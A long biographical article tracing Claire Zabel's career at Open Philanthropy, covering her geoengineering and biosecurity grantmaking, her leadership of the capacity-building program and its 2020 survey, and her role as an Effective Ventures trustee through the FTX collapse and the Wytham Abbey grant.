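# Claire Zabel's career: from research analyst to leader of capacity-building grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

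## Education, first research and work on biosecurity, to 2019

Claire Zabel is a grantmaker who specialises in global catastrophic risks. She is a managing director at Coefficient Giving, which researches causes and advises wealthy donors on grants, and she leads its AI Short Timelines Special Projects team. According to her current staff biography (*Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving), the team finds and sets up projects that she thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives soon. She previously ran the organisation's program for bringing people into work on catastrophic risks. She first worked on climate engineering and pandemics.

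### Open Philanthropy and the ideas behind it

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy for Zabel's first ten years there, until it changed its name in November 2025. Most of the money it directs belongs to Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually pays for them. Other donors have joined more recently and supplied over $200 million in 2025.

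The organisation grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell started a side project, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any field, and Tuna and Moskovitz became its partners. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 but kept it inside GiveWell. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that they later separated the two because GiveWell looked for proven, cost-effective programs, while Open Philanthropy looked for important, neglected and tractable causes and accepted debatable judgement calls that might have hurt GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The separation took effect on 1 June 2017, with GiveWell selling the project's assets to a new company for $2.65 million and 15 employees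 moving across.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some of its members also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a great deal about global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe harm to people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control of advanced AI, because a disaster that wrecked civilisation would also take away the future that would have followed. Open Philanthropy funded work to help people alive now and work to improve the long-run future, and Zabel worked on the latter.

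### Stanford, geoengineering and the start in 2015

Zabel earned a B.S. and an M.S. in Earth Systems at Stanford University, where she researched the science, ethics and governance of solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away. In 2014 she won Stanford's Miller-Marsden Prize for Innovative Research on the Environment, a cash prize for Earth Systems students. Entrants submitted a research paper and a letter arguing that it was innovative. Her paper was probably about geoengineering, but this is a guess, because the list of winners doesn't include paper titles.

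In a student newspaper article, *A different take on giving back* (Zabel, 2015), she urged Stanford students to consider using high-earning careers to help people in need, an idea then popular in effective altruism.

Her two staff biographies differ on what came next. According to the older one, she joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in August 2015. The current one lists, without dates, a job as a research analyst at GiveWell before she joined. Both probably describe the same job. Open Philanthropy was still a project within GiveWell in August 2015, and it set a goal for 2016 of becoming separate, with "its own employees and financials". Anyone who started on the project in 2015 was therefore most likely a GiveWell employee until the split. Neither biography confirms this explanation, and she could also have had a separate job at GiveWell before August 2015.

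Zabel continued to work on her Stanford subject at Open Philanthropy. The organization was interested in geoengineering before she joined, having published an investigation of it in 2013 and recommended a grant on its governance in July 2015. In April 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.5 million over five years for a new Solar Geoengineering Research Program at Harvard. Zabel, still a research analyst, had handled the discussions with the program's leaders, David Keith and Gernot Wagner. The argument for the grant was that early research would leave the world better informed if governments ever seriously considered using the technology. There were also substantial reservations. Harvard might have found the money elsewhere, in which case the grant would achieve nothing. Progress in geoengineering might weaken efforts to cut emissions, or countries might quarrel over whether to deploy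 it.

Open Philanthropy also recorded an 80% chance that it would consider the grant a success in ten years. The forecast is loose because Open Philanthropy would judge the result itself and set no criterion for success, but most funders don't make numerical forecasts. In September 2017 Zabel was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposed grant and makes the case for or against it, on a further $2 million. The money went to a group that, according to Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative*, involves experts from developing countries in the governance of the technology.

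### The 2017 talk on biosecurity

By 2017 Zabel was also working on biosecurity, which involves preventing and containing dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. She presented Open Philanthropy's early thinking on the subject at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. In *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, Zabel (2017) focused on what Open Philanthropy called global catastrophic biological risks, events bad enough to threaten the long-term future of civilisation. She guessed that such an event would have to kill or severely impair a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza did, which implied hundreds of millions or even billions of deaths. Ebola and Zika, though tragic, fell outside this definition.

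She then ranked the possible causes, putting deliberate attacks first, laboratory accidents second and natural outbreaks last. She expected many people to disagree, so she spent a good part of the talk explaining why she thought the natural risk was low. No natural disease had ended humanity, and none in recent times had brought civilisation close to collapse. She knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving another mammal species extinct. Medicine had also improved enormously. Finally, she argued from evolution that a very severe illness tends to confine its victims to bed or kill them before they can spread it widely.

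She raised the objections herself, noting that travel now carries disease around the globe and that an interdependent economy may be more fragile than the scattered societies of the past. She also conceded that the historical record was thin for deliberate attacks. This is a problem for her argument, because if a lack of precedents counts against natural pandemics, it ought to count against deliberate ones too. Her answer has to come from another part of the talk, where she described biotechnology becoming cheaper, more capable and more widely available faster than governments or norms could adapt. A long record is much better evidence about a hazard that changes slowly than about one that technology is changing. The argument is reasonable, but it supports the claim that the deliberate risk is growing better than it supports any particular level of risk. Zabel offered no probabilities and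 called the whole picture preliminary.

Her audience knew more about AI, so she compared biosecurity with it. She thought biological risk was the smaller threat to the far future. Well-designed AI might also bring enormous benefits, whereas in biosecurity "the best outcome is just nothing". More of the danger than in AI came from people who meant harm, as opposed to well-meaning researchers who made mistakes. She also saw many more relevant actors on both sides, whereas AI had a few leading laboratories. One encouraging difference was that defenders could develop countermeasures without the cooperation of whoever posed the threat.

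Zabel said that the existing field mostly studied much smaller events, and that discussing outbreaks with more than a million deaths had until recently been close to taboo. She attributed this partly to a long shortage of money, which had kept researchers on problems whose relevance funders could easily see. Many researchers had left, and young people struggled to enter the field. She asked listeners who cared about the far future, and who might suit policy or biomedical work, to consider the field and to talk to her about what was stopping them. She thought effective altruists would bring a willingness to set explicit priorities and a concern for people not yet born. She also asked them to do a lot of work without sharing it widely, which was less natural to that audience. When a questioner asked what a laboratory capable of harm would cost, she declined to say.

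### A medium investigation

One of the goals Zabel listed in 2017 was medical countermeasures, which Open Philanthropy's science advisers had begun looking into. In April 2018, Open Philanthropy published the result, *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens*, which she drafted. Open Philanthropy called it a "medium investigation", its term for a relatively brief look at an area to decide what deserves further research. It examined whether scientific research, especially on vaccines and antiviral drugs, could make a catastrophic viral pandemic much less likely, and whether there was useful work that nobody was paying for.

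Chris Somerville and Heather Youngs, biochemists on the staff, did most of the research. They were scientific generalists with no previous expertise in the topic, and each spent about seven weeks on it. Daniel Martin-Alarcon, a former adviser, spent about two. The three reviewed the scientific literature, looked at clinical trials, contacted companies and researchers, and produced some 150 pages of rough notes for internal use. Zabel and her colleague Nick Beckstead reviewed this material. Zabel worked out what it meant for a funder and turned it into a public page, which the scientists then checked.

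The three main areas came out quite differently:

| Area | What the staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Valuable but crowded; many of the best lines of research perhaps fully funded already | A few specific projects identified; a closer look might find more |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | Limited attention from other funders | Plans to fund work |
| Diagnostic tests | Highly crowded | Lower priority |

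The second row shows the reasoning best. Broad-spectrum antivirals are drugs that work against many viruses, perhaps including ones nobody has seen before. Zabel's draft suggested that companies might neglect them because they are expensive to develop and a product for rare catastrophes brings in no steady revenue. The spending figures are consistent with that explanation. A database search for "broad-spectrum antivirals" found 55 grants worth about $17 million in 2015, while the US National Institutes of Health allocated an estimated $1.7 billion to biodefence research in 2016. The years and categories don't match, so the hundredfold gap is only a rough indication. The scientists were most interested in drugs that target machinery in the patient's own cells that many viruses need, and they found no sign that anyone was developing the leading candidates for this purpose. Zabel still thought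 these drugs unlikely to prove fully safe and effective, because most new drugs fail. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund the work anyway, because supporting an unlikely project that nobody else is funding can be worth more than supporting a more promising one that already has many funders.

Somerville and Youngs saw no substantial obstacles remaining to developing a vaccine in under 100 days, depending on the type of pathogen. But they thought it only slightly more likely than not that rapid development would become possible against most pathogens of concern within 20 years. Either judgement alone would be misleading, but they can both be right, because the first leaves out safety and efficacy testing and doesn't cover every pathogen.

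Outsiders could check only part of this because, as Zabel wrote on the page, many claims rested on the unpublished notes and on conversations with the two scientists. She also left out information where public discussion might add to the risks without enough benefit. These limits seem acceptable in a document meant to steer further research, but they would make it a weak basis for someone else's funding decisions.

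### Half her time on biosecurity, 2018–2019

At EA Global in San Francisco in 2018, Zabel introduced herself as a program officer in global catastrophic risks who spent about half her time on biosecurity. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel (2018) said less about the size of the threat than she had the year before, and more about who should work on it and how.

Her first topic was an experiment in which Open Philanthropy had offered to pay for graduate study and internships for people who wanted to work on catastrophic biological risks. It had accepted six applicants. It wanted to get people who shared its priorities into the field sooner and with fewer money worries. She wasn't sure that a lack of money was holding such people back. She also worried that a grant from Open Philanthropy would look like an endorsement of a career path that nobody yet understood well.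 The experiment was capacity building on a small scale, meaning funding that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than funding the work itself.

She then explained why people in the field should be careful with what they publish, using two concepts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The unilateralist's curse arises when many well-meaning people can each release something and each judges separately whether that would be harmful. Sooner or later somebody will judge wrongly, and one release is about as bad as many. Zabel once wanted to share a document with a person she trusted and saw almost no downside, but she held it back because an adviser whose judgement she respected disagreed. She argued that if everyone acted on their own confidence, the group's safety would depend on its least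 cautious member. She acknowledged that secrecy made it harder to recruit people and harder for them to choose what to work on.

Her career advice was tentative, and she told newcomers to expect it to change within a year. She thought effective altruists might do best to work on measures that matter only in the worst case, because people dealing with everyday outbreaks have little reason to develop them. She suggested that newcomers who couldn't choose between science and policy start with science, since moving from technical to non-technical work is easier than the reverse.

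When asked how established biosecurity experts had received Open Philanthropy, Zabel said that many were interested, but some feared that speculative catastrophes would draw money away from people who were suffering now. She called that worry very reasonable. Earlier in the talk, she had pointed out that Open Philanthropy also helped people now through other programs, such as global health. That partly answers the worry for a funder with several programs, but not for a researcher or government agency with a single budget.

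Zabel referred the same questioner to a colleague, Jamie, the program officer who specialised in biosecurity and had done much more of the grantmaking. According to her current biography, she oversaw the biosecurity team from 2018 to 2019 and began running the capacity-building team in 2018. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described the biosecurity program as largely "in transition" while it waited for a new program officer, due to start in April 2019. The program still made grants in 2018, including ones to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, though Karnofsky did not say who had handled them. The dates suggest that Zabel looked after the program between specialists.

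## Running the capacity-building program, 2019–2024

Zabel's longest job at Open Philanthropy was running its program to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. She took it over from Nick Beckstead, who had reviewed the antiviral research with her and had been running the program part-time. Open Philanthropy lists him, for instance, as one of two investigators of a $510,000 grant to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Coefficient Giving dates her leadership from 2018, but she has written that she took over in early 2019. The dates probably differ because the handover was gradual, since she was also looking after biosecurity at the time.

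Most of what outsiders know about how she ran the program comes from a post of 10 March 2022, *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022), and from her replies to comments on it. Open Philanthropy's other longtermist teams funded work on the risks themselves, such as AI safety research. Her team, which later changed its name, funded things like career advice and student groups, which might lead people to do that research. She thought this was valuable because most of the projects she knew of lacked suitable people who shared their aims, while grantmakers had plenty of money still to allocate. She was recruiting for her team when she wrote the post, which gave her a reason to make the program sound attractive, but she also spent a good part of it discussing her own mistakes.

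### Staff and spending

Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined her in 2020, and Asya Bergal in 2021. The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. In 2022, it had committed more than $65 million by 10 March, although Zabel cautioned that a few unusually large grants accounted for some of this and that important details were still undecided. A small part of the money was also going to programs that would regrant it, which would require additional work.

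She warned that these totals could mislead readers about what the program achieved. She thought that even among grants good enough to fund, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. She reported the totals anyway because they were easy to report and she thought they mostly rose with the number of worthwhile projects.

### How the team judged a grant

In the early years, Zabel spent much of her time deciding whether proposals were good enough to fund. The investigator had to ask, in effect, how many additional promising people a grant would bring, per dollar, into the work Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered most important, mainly AI safety and biosecurity. The recruits' quality mattered as well as their number, because the team expected some careers to do far more good than others.

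The team drew on the applicant's own research and figures, the team's experience of funding the same organisation before, and later a survey of people already in the field. Open Philanthropy could recommend a grant if its expected value per dollar appeared to exceed the bar, which Zabel defined as the value of the "longtermist last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant that Open Philanthropy would otherwise ever make from its longtermist funds.

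Nobody could do this calculation precisely, because it requires guessing what someone will achieve over a whole career and what Open Philanthropy might be funding decades later. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, wrote that he had seen several attempts to estimate value per dollar formally, and that none had given answers he trusted enough to override informal judgement. Zabel also noticed that she and other grantmakers could spend a lot of time on proposals close to the bar, where the decision matters least because the grant is worth about as much as the money would achieve elsewhere.

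Until February 2022, a separate committee set the size of the largest grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and outside advisers read what the organisations submitted, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes, so that one member's enthusiasm affected the result even if the others didn't share it. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists the committee as the investigator for two grants totalling $7.5 million in February 2021 to an organisation central to the movement.

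Open Philanthropy had created the committee because it found these organisations hard to judge and felt it wasn't overseeing them well enough, given how much of their funding it provided. It also wanted its judgements to depend less on one program officer. When it closed the committee, Zabel's team and a new team focused on global health took over the work. The change gave Zabel more responsibility for the movement's biggest organisations, though her team had grown to four by then.

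Outsiders can usually see little of this reasoning, as with her grants to Stanford, her old university. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards taught a course there called "Preventing Human Extinction". Zabel investigated a December 2019 grant of $250,000 to them for student research and a speaker series, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University*. She also investigated a grant of $1.5 million over two years to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, for the same two teachers to add student fellowships, career development and faculty support. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* dates the grant to January 2021.

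A much smaller grant reimbursed the initiative for copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, to give to conference attendees. Open Philanthropy named Zabel as investigator and put the amount at up to $24,000. Good Ventures lists what seems to be the same grant at $9,931, perhaps because the organisers needed fewer books than planned. At the other extreme, the program paid most of the cost of buying Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

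Open Philanthropy had published its reservations about the Harvard geoengineering grant, along with a forecast of success. The Stanford pages describe in a paragraph what the money was for, but contain no estimate of how many students would go on to work on catastrophic risks, so outsiders can't check whether the grants passed the test Zabel described.

### The 2020 survey

The team's best public evidence about recruitment is a survey it ran between September and November 2020. Zabel managed the project, and Rose (2021) wrote up the results in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*. They invited 242 people and 217 replied. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity had suggested most of the names. The advisers looked for people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good and whom they had come to rate more highly since mid-2017. Zabel then applied her own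 judgement to the list. Respondents received $200 for a questionnaire that Rose guessed took about three hours.

The survey first asked people to choose four things in their lives, of any kind, that had most increased the good they expected to do. It then asked about 34 particular organisations, writings and meeting places. Each of these earned ten points for helping someone a lot, three for helping and one for helping slightly, and lost the same number for hindering them. The team also weighted respondents by how much good it expected their careers to do, so a person with a weight of 100 counted twice as much as one with a weight of 50. Rose found it uncomfortable to rank people like this and stressed how rough the numbers were, and the team kept them private.

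Before the survey, Zabel and Rose thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered over a hundred times as much as the others. Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the differences looked large but well short of that. Among the 34 items, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, books and other writings 20–30%, and groups and online forums 10–20%. 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism both did well on every measure of influence the team used. On one measure that also counted conversations and advice, individuals got about 30% of the credit, and some rivalled whole organisations.

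Student groups mattered much more than other local groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to all groups. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been a better age. Zabel later said that the team's research had led to more interest in reaching high-school students.

Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Rose suggested mostly ignoring its score, since respondents knew who was asking and may have been crediting it for other organisations it funded. The main results don't seem to depend entirely on whom Zabel chose to invite, though. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a separate survey of the wider movement, also found that people often credited personal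 contacts, 80,000 Hours and local groups.

Nearly all of the respondents were success stories, which is a more serious problem for judging grants. The survey mostly missed people whom a student group had put off, or who had started towards this work and then left. It also had no comparison group to show what the respondents would have done without the projects they credited. Someone who discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours might have discovered it through a friend a year later, in which case the grant only brought their career forward by a year. The questionnaire included a question about whether something else would have had a similar effect, but this is hard to know about one's own life. The survey is decent evidence about the routes people took into the field, but much weaker evidence about how many people the grants added.

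### From judging proposals to creating programs

By 2022 Zabel thought the team should spend less time judging proposals. She knew the main grantees well, and a fifth review of the same organisation taught her much less than the first. The survey and some unpublished research suggested that past grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. Much more longtermist money had also become available, which lowered the bar for funding. If most proposals of a familiar kind were going to be approved, further checking would rarely change a decision.

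The team therefore began creating programs and inviting people to apply. By March 2022 it had an open request for outreach projects, grants for developing university courses, early-career funding and undergraduate scholarships. It later added fellowships for people who organise university groups. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the longtermist teams had found hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects through open calls that year.

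These programs often looked expensive by the old measure of cost-effectiveness, or results per dollar. Zabel justified them by what she called time-effectiveness, or results per hour of scarce skilled labour. Career advising at 80,000 Hours costs fairly little for each person who changes career, but takes many hours from somebody who understands the field. A scholarship costs far more but takes much less of that person's time.

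An example with invented numbers shows how the better choice can change. Suppose a funder has 2,000 hours of skilled work to use, and each career change takes $20,000 and 100 of those hours through advising, or $80,000 and 20 hours through scholarships.

| Invented budget | Advising only | Scholarships only |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours and $1 million | 20 career changes; hours run out | 12 career changes; money runs out |
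| 2,000 hours and $8 million | 20 career changes; hours run out | 100 career changes; both run out |

Advising costs a quarter as much per career change as scholarships in both rows, but advising alone would leave $7.6 million of the larger budget unspent. The smaller budget produces the most career changes when split between the two, with 18 through advising and 8 through scholarships.

Many of the scholarships were also more cost-effective than the last dollar of spending, Zabel told a reader who thought they passed only on the time-based measure. Advising was better value on average, but 80,000 Hours couldn't usefully absorb unlimited money for it. The time-based measure mainly affected what the team worked on first. She thought it might matter more to someone choosing a project, who could perhaps achieve more by advertising a good piece of writing widely than by mentoring a few people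 for a low salary, even though advertising would cost more. She called the idea a heuristic and had no exchange rate between hours and dollars that she trusted.

The argument seems right as far as it goes, but like the survey, it doesn't show how many people would have entered the field anyway. Students who would have done so can still accept a scholarship. In the $8 million example, scholarships lose their lead over advising if more than 80% of recipients would have made the change without the money, assuming that advising changes careers that would otherwise have stayed the same. Open Philanthropy has not published the real percentage.

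### Mistakes, and mistakes she feared

Zabel took most of the blame for the team's errors, since her colleagues had joined recently and she made the final decisions on strategy. She thought she had hired too slowly and wanted too much confidence in candidates before hiring them. She had also been slow to value time over money, and had kept asking grantees for too much information. She wished she had argued harder for promising grants with little evidence behind them, and admitted that worry about her reputation had sometimes held her back. She also took on too many projects, so nobody on the team could give full attention to one that deserved it.

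When a reader involved in hiring asked about the first of these, she said she wasn't recommending fast hiring to everyone. She often advised inexperienced founders to be more careful. In her experience, they would give a new employee a difficult research question, with no plan for training them, and assume the work would get done. She thought quick hiring made more sense for well-defined, easily checked work under an experienced manager who was prepared to dismiss someone.

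Another reader asked what had gone well. Zabel was mostly satisfied when she looked back at the grants she had made and those she had turned down. She saw far more grants with mediocre results than good grants she had missed. She thought serious missed opportunities and grants that did real harm were both rare, and about equally common. She didn't name any of them.

Zabel's biggest worry about the future was measurability bias, a preference for work that produces impressive numbers. A program that reaches thousands of people is easy to boast about, but on reflection she thought that helping a few exceptional people was often slightly more promising. She expected the danger to grow as the team did, because she would have to rely more on metrics and on other people's judgement.

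She also feared motivated reasoning about AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, had told her that catastrophe was very likely and that most or all approaches to preventing it had little hope of working. When she went through the arguments, much of this made sense to her, but it frightened her, and she noticed herself flinching away from it. She would have less chance to help in such a world, so she had a motive to underestimate how likely it was. She thought it often made sense to plan for the worlds where one can do the most good, but worried that this could hide ways of making a bad situation worse.

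One commenter feared that reputation would increasingly replace evaluation, pointing out that the movement is small and that trusting a reputation is easier than finding out whether an unknown applicant shares a funder's aims. Zabel agreed that this needed watching very closely, but proposed no safeguard. Her own changes made the problem harder to avoid, because spending less time on checking meant relying more on trust. The survey had also started with people she and her advisers knew. Open calls help a little because strangers can apply, but someone still has to read their applications.

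### A higher bar

The plentiful funding behind these changes shrank in 2022. Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value that year, according to Berger, and in November the FTX Future Fund, another large longtermist funder, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments that month while it worked out a new bar for funding, and ended the pause around the new year.

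Karnofsky asked each team leader to rank the team's grants from the previous 18 months, then merged the lists and divided them into tiers. About 40% of the money had gone to grants in the top four tiers, which Open Philanthropy would still fund. About another 30% had gone to the fifth tier, which it would fund under certain conditions. He estimated that about 55% of the spending would have qualified under the new rules. That estimate covers all the longtermist teams, so the share for Zabel's team could have been higher or lower.

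In March 2022 Zabel wished that she had moved sooner towards spending money to save time, a regret that looks different given that money was much tighter within a year. The program still considered time-effectiveness to some extent, as one condition for funding a fifth-tier grant was that it shouldn't take long to investigate. The program also kept its open calls. By about spring 2024 it had made more than 1,080 grants worth over $350 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*.

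## Board and advisory roles, and the Wytham Abbey grant

Alongside her job, Zabel held several unpaid positions in the effective altruism movement. By early 2017 she was on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, and she helped moderate the movement's Facebook group. In March that year she joined an advisory panel at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups.

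### The 2017 advisory panel

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found CEA, had originally proposed a more powerful community panel. It would make recommendations when somebody violated a set of principles that the whole movement had agreed on. Others worried that this would give one body too much influence. As MacAskill explained in *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* (2017), CEA settled for a small panel to advise it on those of its own decisions that mattered to the community and might be controversial. His example was a change CEA had already made to the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income, so that the pledge no longer favoured a particular cause.

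The first members were Zabel, Peter Hurford, Alexander Gordon-Brown and Julia Wise, who worked for CEA as its community liaison and brought the panel its questions. The panel had no vote, and CEA's trustees still made the decisions.

Some readers of the announcement doubted that such well-connected people could offer an outside view. Zabel felt free to criticise CEA but conceded that she might be in an echo chamber too similar to CEA's for her to help as much as an outsider could. When a reader challenged the members to disagree with CEA publicly, she objected to encouraging students to take the pledge. She compared it to urging young people to marry before they know much about themselves or their future.

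### Trustee of Effective Ventures

Zabel gained formal authority over CEA two years later, when she became a trustee of the charity behind it. Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* dates her appointment to 18 July 2019 and her resignation to 28 March 2024. Beckstead, her predecessor in the capacity-building program, had left the board in April 2019 and returned in 2021.

Trustees control a charity's work, management and administration on behalf of its beneficiaries, according to *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation* by the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales. Effective Ventures Foundation's trustees were also company directors, responsible for its accounts and for protecting its assets against fraud. They left daily operations to a chief executive and the heads of individual projects.

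The charity was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until August 2022, when it became Effective Ventures Foundation. It added "(UK)" to its name in February 2023, and it had a sister charity in the United States. One of its many projects, CEA, kept the old name. Others included 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the grantmaker EA Funds and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Each project had its own leader and budget but relied on the charity for its legal existence, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. A legal or financial problem in one project could therefore affect all of them, and the same few trustees had to oversee them all. The board had three members when Zabel joined and five in late 2022.

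### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Two of the five trustees had ties to its philanthropic arm. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. The board excluded both from decisions about FTX. One of the remaining three trustees resigned in February 2023, leaving Zabel and Tasha McCauley to handle FTX matters until Lincoln Quirk joined in May.

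The trustees reported the situation to the Charity Commission within eight days. They set aside the FTX money the charity still held, about £3.3 million plus $300,000. They also obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, because handling money that might come from a crime can be an offence. The British and American charities hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate their relationship with FTX. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents.

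Zach Robinson, who ran the American charity, announced in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at either charity knew of the fraud (Robinson, 2023). The lawyer who led the investigation publicly confirmed this summary. The charities kept the details private, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators found other warning signs that the charities' leaders had missed. Robinson also announced that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity's share was about £3.3 million.

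Some people wanted the board to go further than recusal. In the discussion *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, one critic argued that trustees need the community's trust, and that a conventional board would already have removed Beckstead and MacAskill. Others replied that nobody had shown that either man had done anything wrong. Another suggestion was a leave of absence, but Zabel said the board had the impression that leave would conflict with a trustee's legal duties. A reader objected that suspending someone's duties is the whole purpose of leave. The two men stepped down in August and September 2023, partly because recusal had left them with too little to contribute.

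Zabel described the board as "somewhat underwater". Before FTX failed, the board had planned to recruit trustees, but the crisis took up the time this needed, and having so few trustees made the crisis harder to handle. The collapse also created urgent work in Zabel's main job.

In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all the projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity. Zabel had wanted to leave about a year before she did, but she and McCauley stayed to guide the charity through the crisis, settle its future and finish recruiting their replacements.

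### The regulator's inquiry

The Charity Commission had opened a statutory inquiry in December 2022 into whether the charity's money was safe and how the trustees managed their relationships with funders. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published two months after Zabel left, was mostly favourable. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed, protected the charity's funds and cooperated fully. They had also responded properly to a separate safeguarding matter, although the Commission advised them to strengthen their policies further.

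The Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before the crisis. The charity had given trustees and staff no formal training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it didn't require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. It also hadn't consistently followed its financial policies or regularly reviewed them as its income grew. In the two FTX cases, the Commission found that it was sometimes unclear whether the trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation, but it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX money.

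The published findings don't mention Open Philanthropy, which gave the charity far more than FTX did, so they contain no judgement of Zabel's position as a trustee who worked for a funder.

### Investigating grants to her own charity

Open Philanthropy supplied £39.0 million of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s £62.0 million income in the year to June 2023. Zabel was the grant investigator for some of Open Philanthropy's grants to the charity while she was a trustee. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* lists the connection under related-party transactions and notes that she had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's decisions about the charity's projects.

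About a month after FTX collapsed, she explained one of these grants on the movement's online forum and mentioned that she was on the board. A reader who had worked in nonprofits for 12 years was astounded that one person could assess a grant of more than £10 million to a charity she helped govern. He argued that a trustee has an interest in the charity getting the money even when the funder would do better to spend it elsewhere. Open Philanthropy could have avoided the problem by asking someone else to investigate.

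In reply to a similar question, Zabel said that large funders commonly sit on the boards of organisations they support. She had joined this board partly because she and others expected each role to help with the other, including in her work as grant investigator. The leaders of both organisations knew about her two roles, and she was unpaid as a trustee.

This answers any suspicion that she hid the arrangement from either organisation or was paid for it, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between her duties. A trustee must act only in the charity's interests, whereas a grant investigator must consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The two duties usually lead to the same decision, because both organisations want good projects to succeed. They conflict when a grant is useful to the charity but not quite good enough for the funder. Zabel also gave no examples of other funders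 who did this, and the critic had won grants from at least 50 funders without encountering it.

Other readers defended the arrangement, arguing that Open Philanthropy provided most of the charity's money and so had good reason to want someone on its board, and that excluding her from grant decisions would have wasted what she learned there. This is a good argument for consulting her, but a colleague could have done that and still made the recommendation. One defender thought Open Philanthropy should at least have publicly disclosed her dual role when it made the grant. After she left, the two organisations remained connected through Eli Rose, a member of her team, who had joined the board in February 2024 and was still a trustee in mid-2025.

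### Wytham Abbey

The grant was for Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house just outside Oxford. Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, and the charity completed the purchase in April 2022. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the grant's main advocate, sat on the charity's six-person board with Zabel, who investigated the grant. He and his wife contributed a small part of the cost. Zabel didn't have the final say, as others at Open Philanthropy had to approve the grant.

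The case for the grant began with the team's survey, in which many people credited events with influencing their careers, especially events where newcomers met experienced people. Open Philanthropy was already supporting dozens of events a year, and the number was growing fast. Suitable venues near the movement's main centres filled up long in advance and often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event. Organisers discovered problems with some venues only after an event had begun. It was harder to persuade busy people to travel to cheaper venues further away, and using those venues took more of the organisers' time. A permanent venue would save some of that time.

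With money plentiful in late 2021, her team was also experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to go, served its main aims and didn't need enormous sums. A country house would normally fail the last condition, but her team estimated the cost in the low millions of dollars because the charity could later sell the building and use the proceeds in place of some funding from Open Philanthropy and others. She thought a loss was quite possible but losing most of the investment was unlikely.

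She had doubts at the time, and told Cotton-Barratt that Open Philanthropy was uncertain. He was leading the purchase but didn't want to be the main person overseeing the house afterwards. She worried that repairs might take much more time and money than he expected. She also wasn't sure that anyone had planned the events carefully enough, or that the purchase should go ahead so quickly without further assessment of the building's condition and value. Open Philanthropy told him it would review how much the venue was used and discuss selling it if things went badly.

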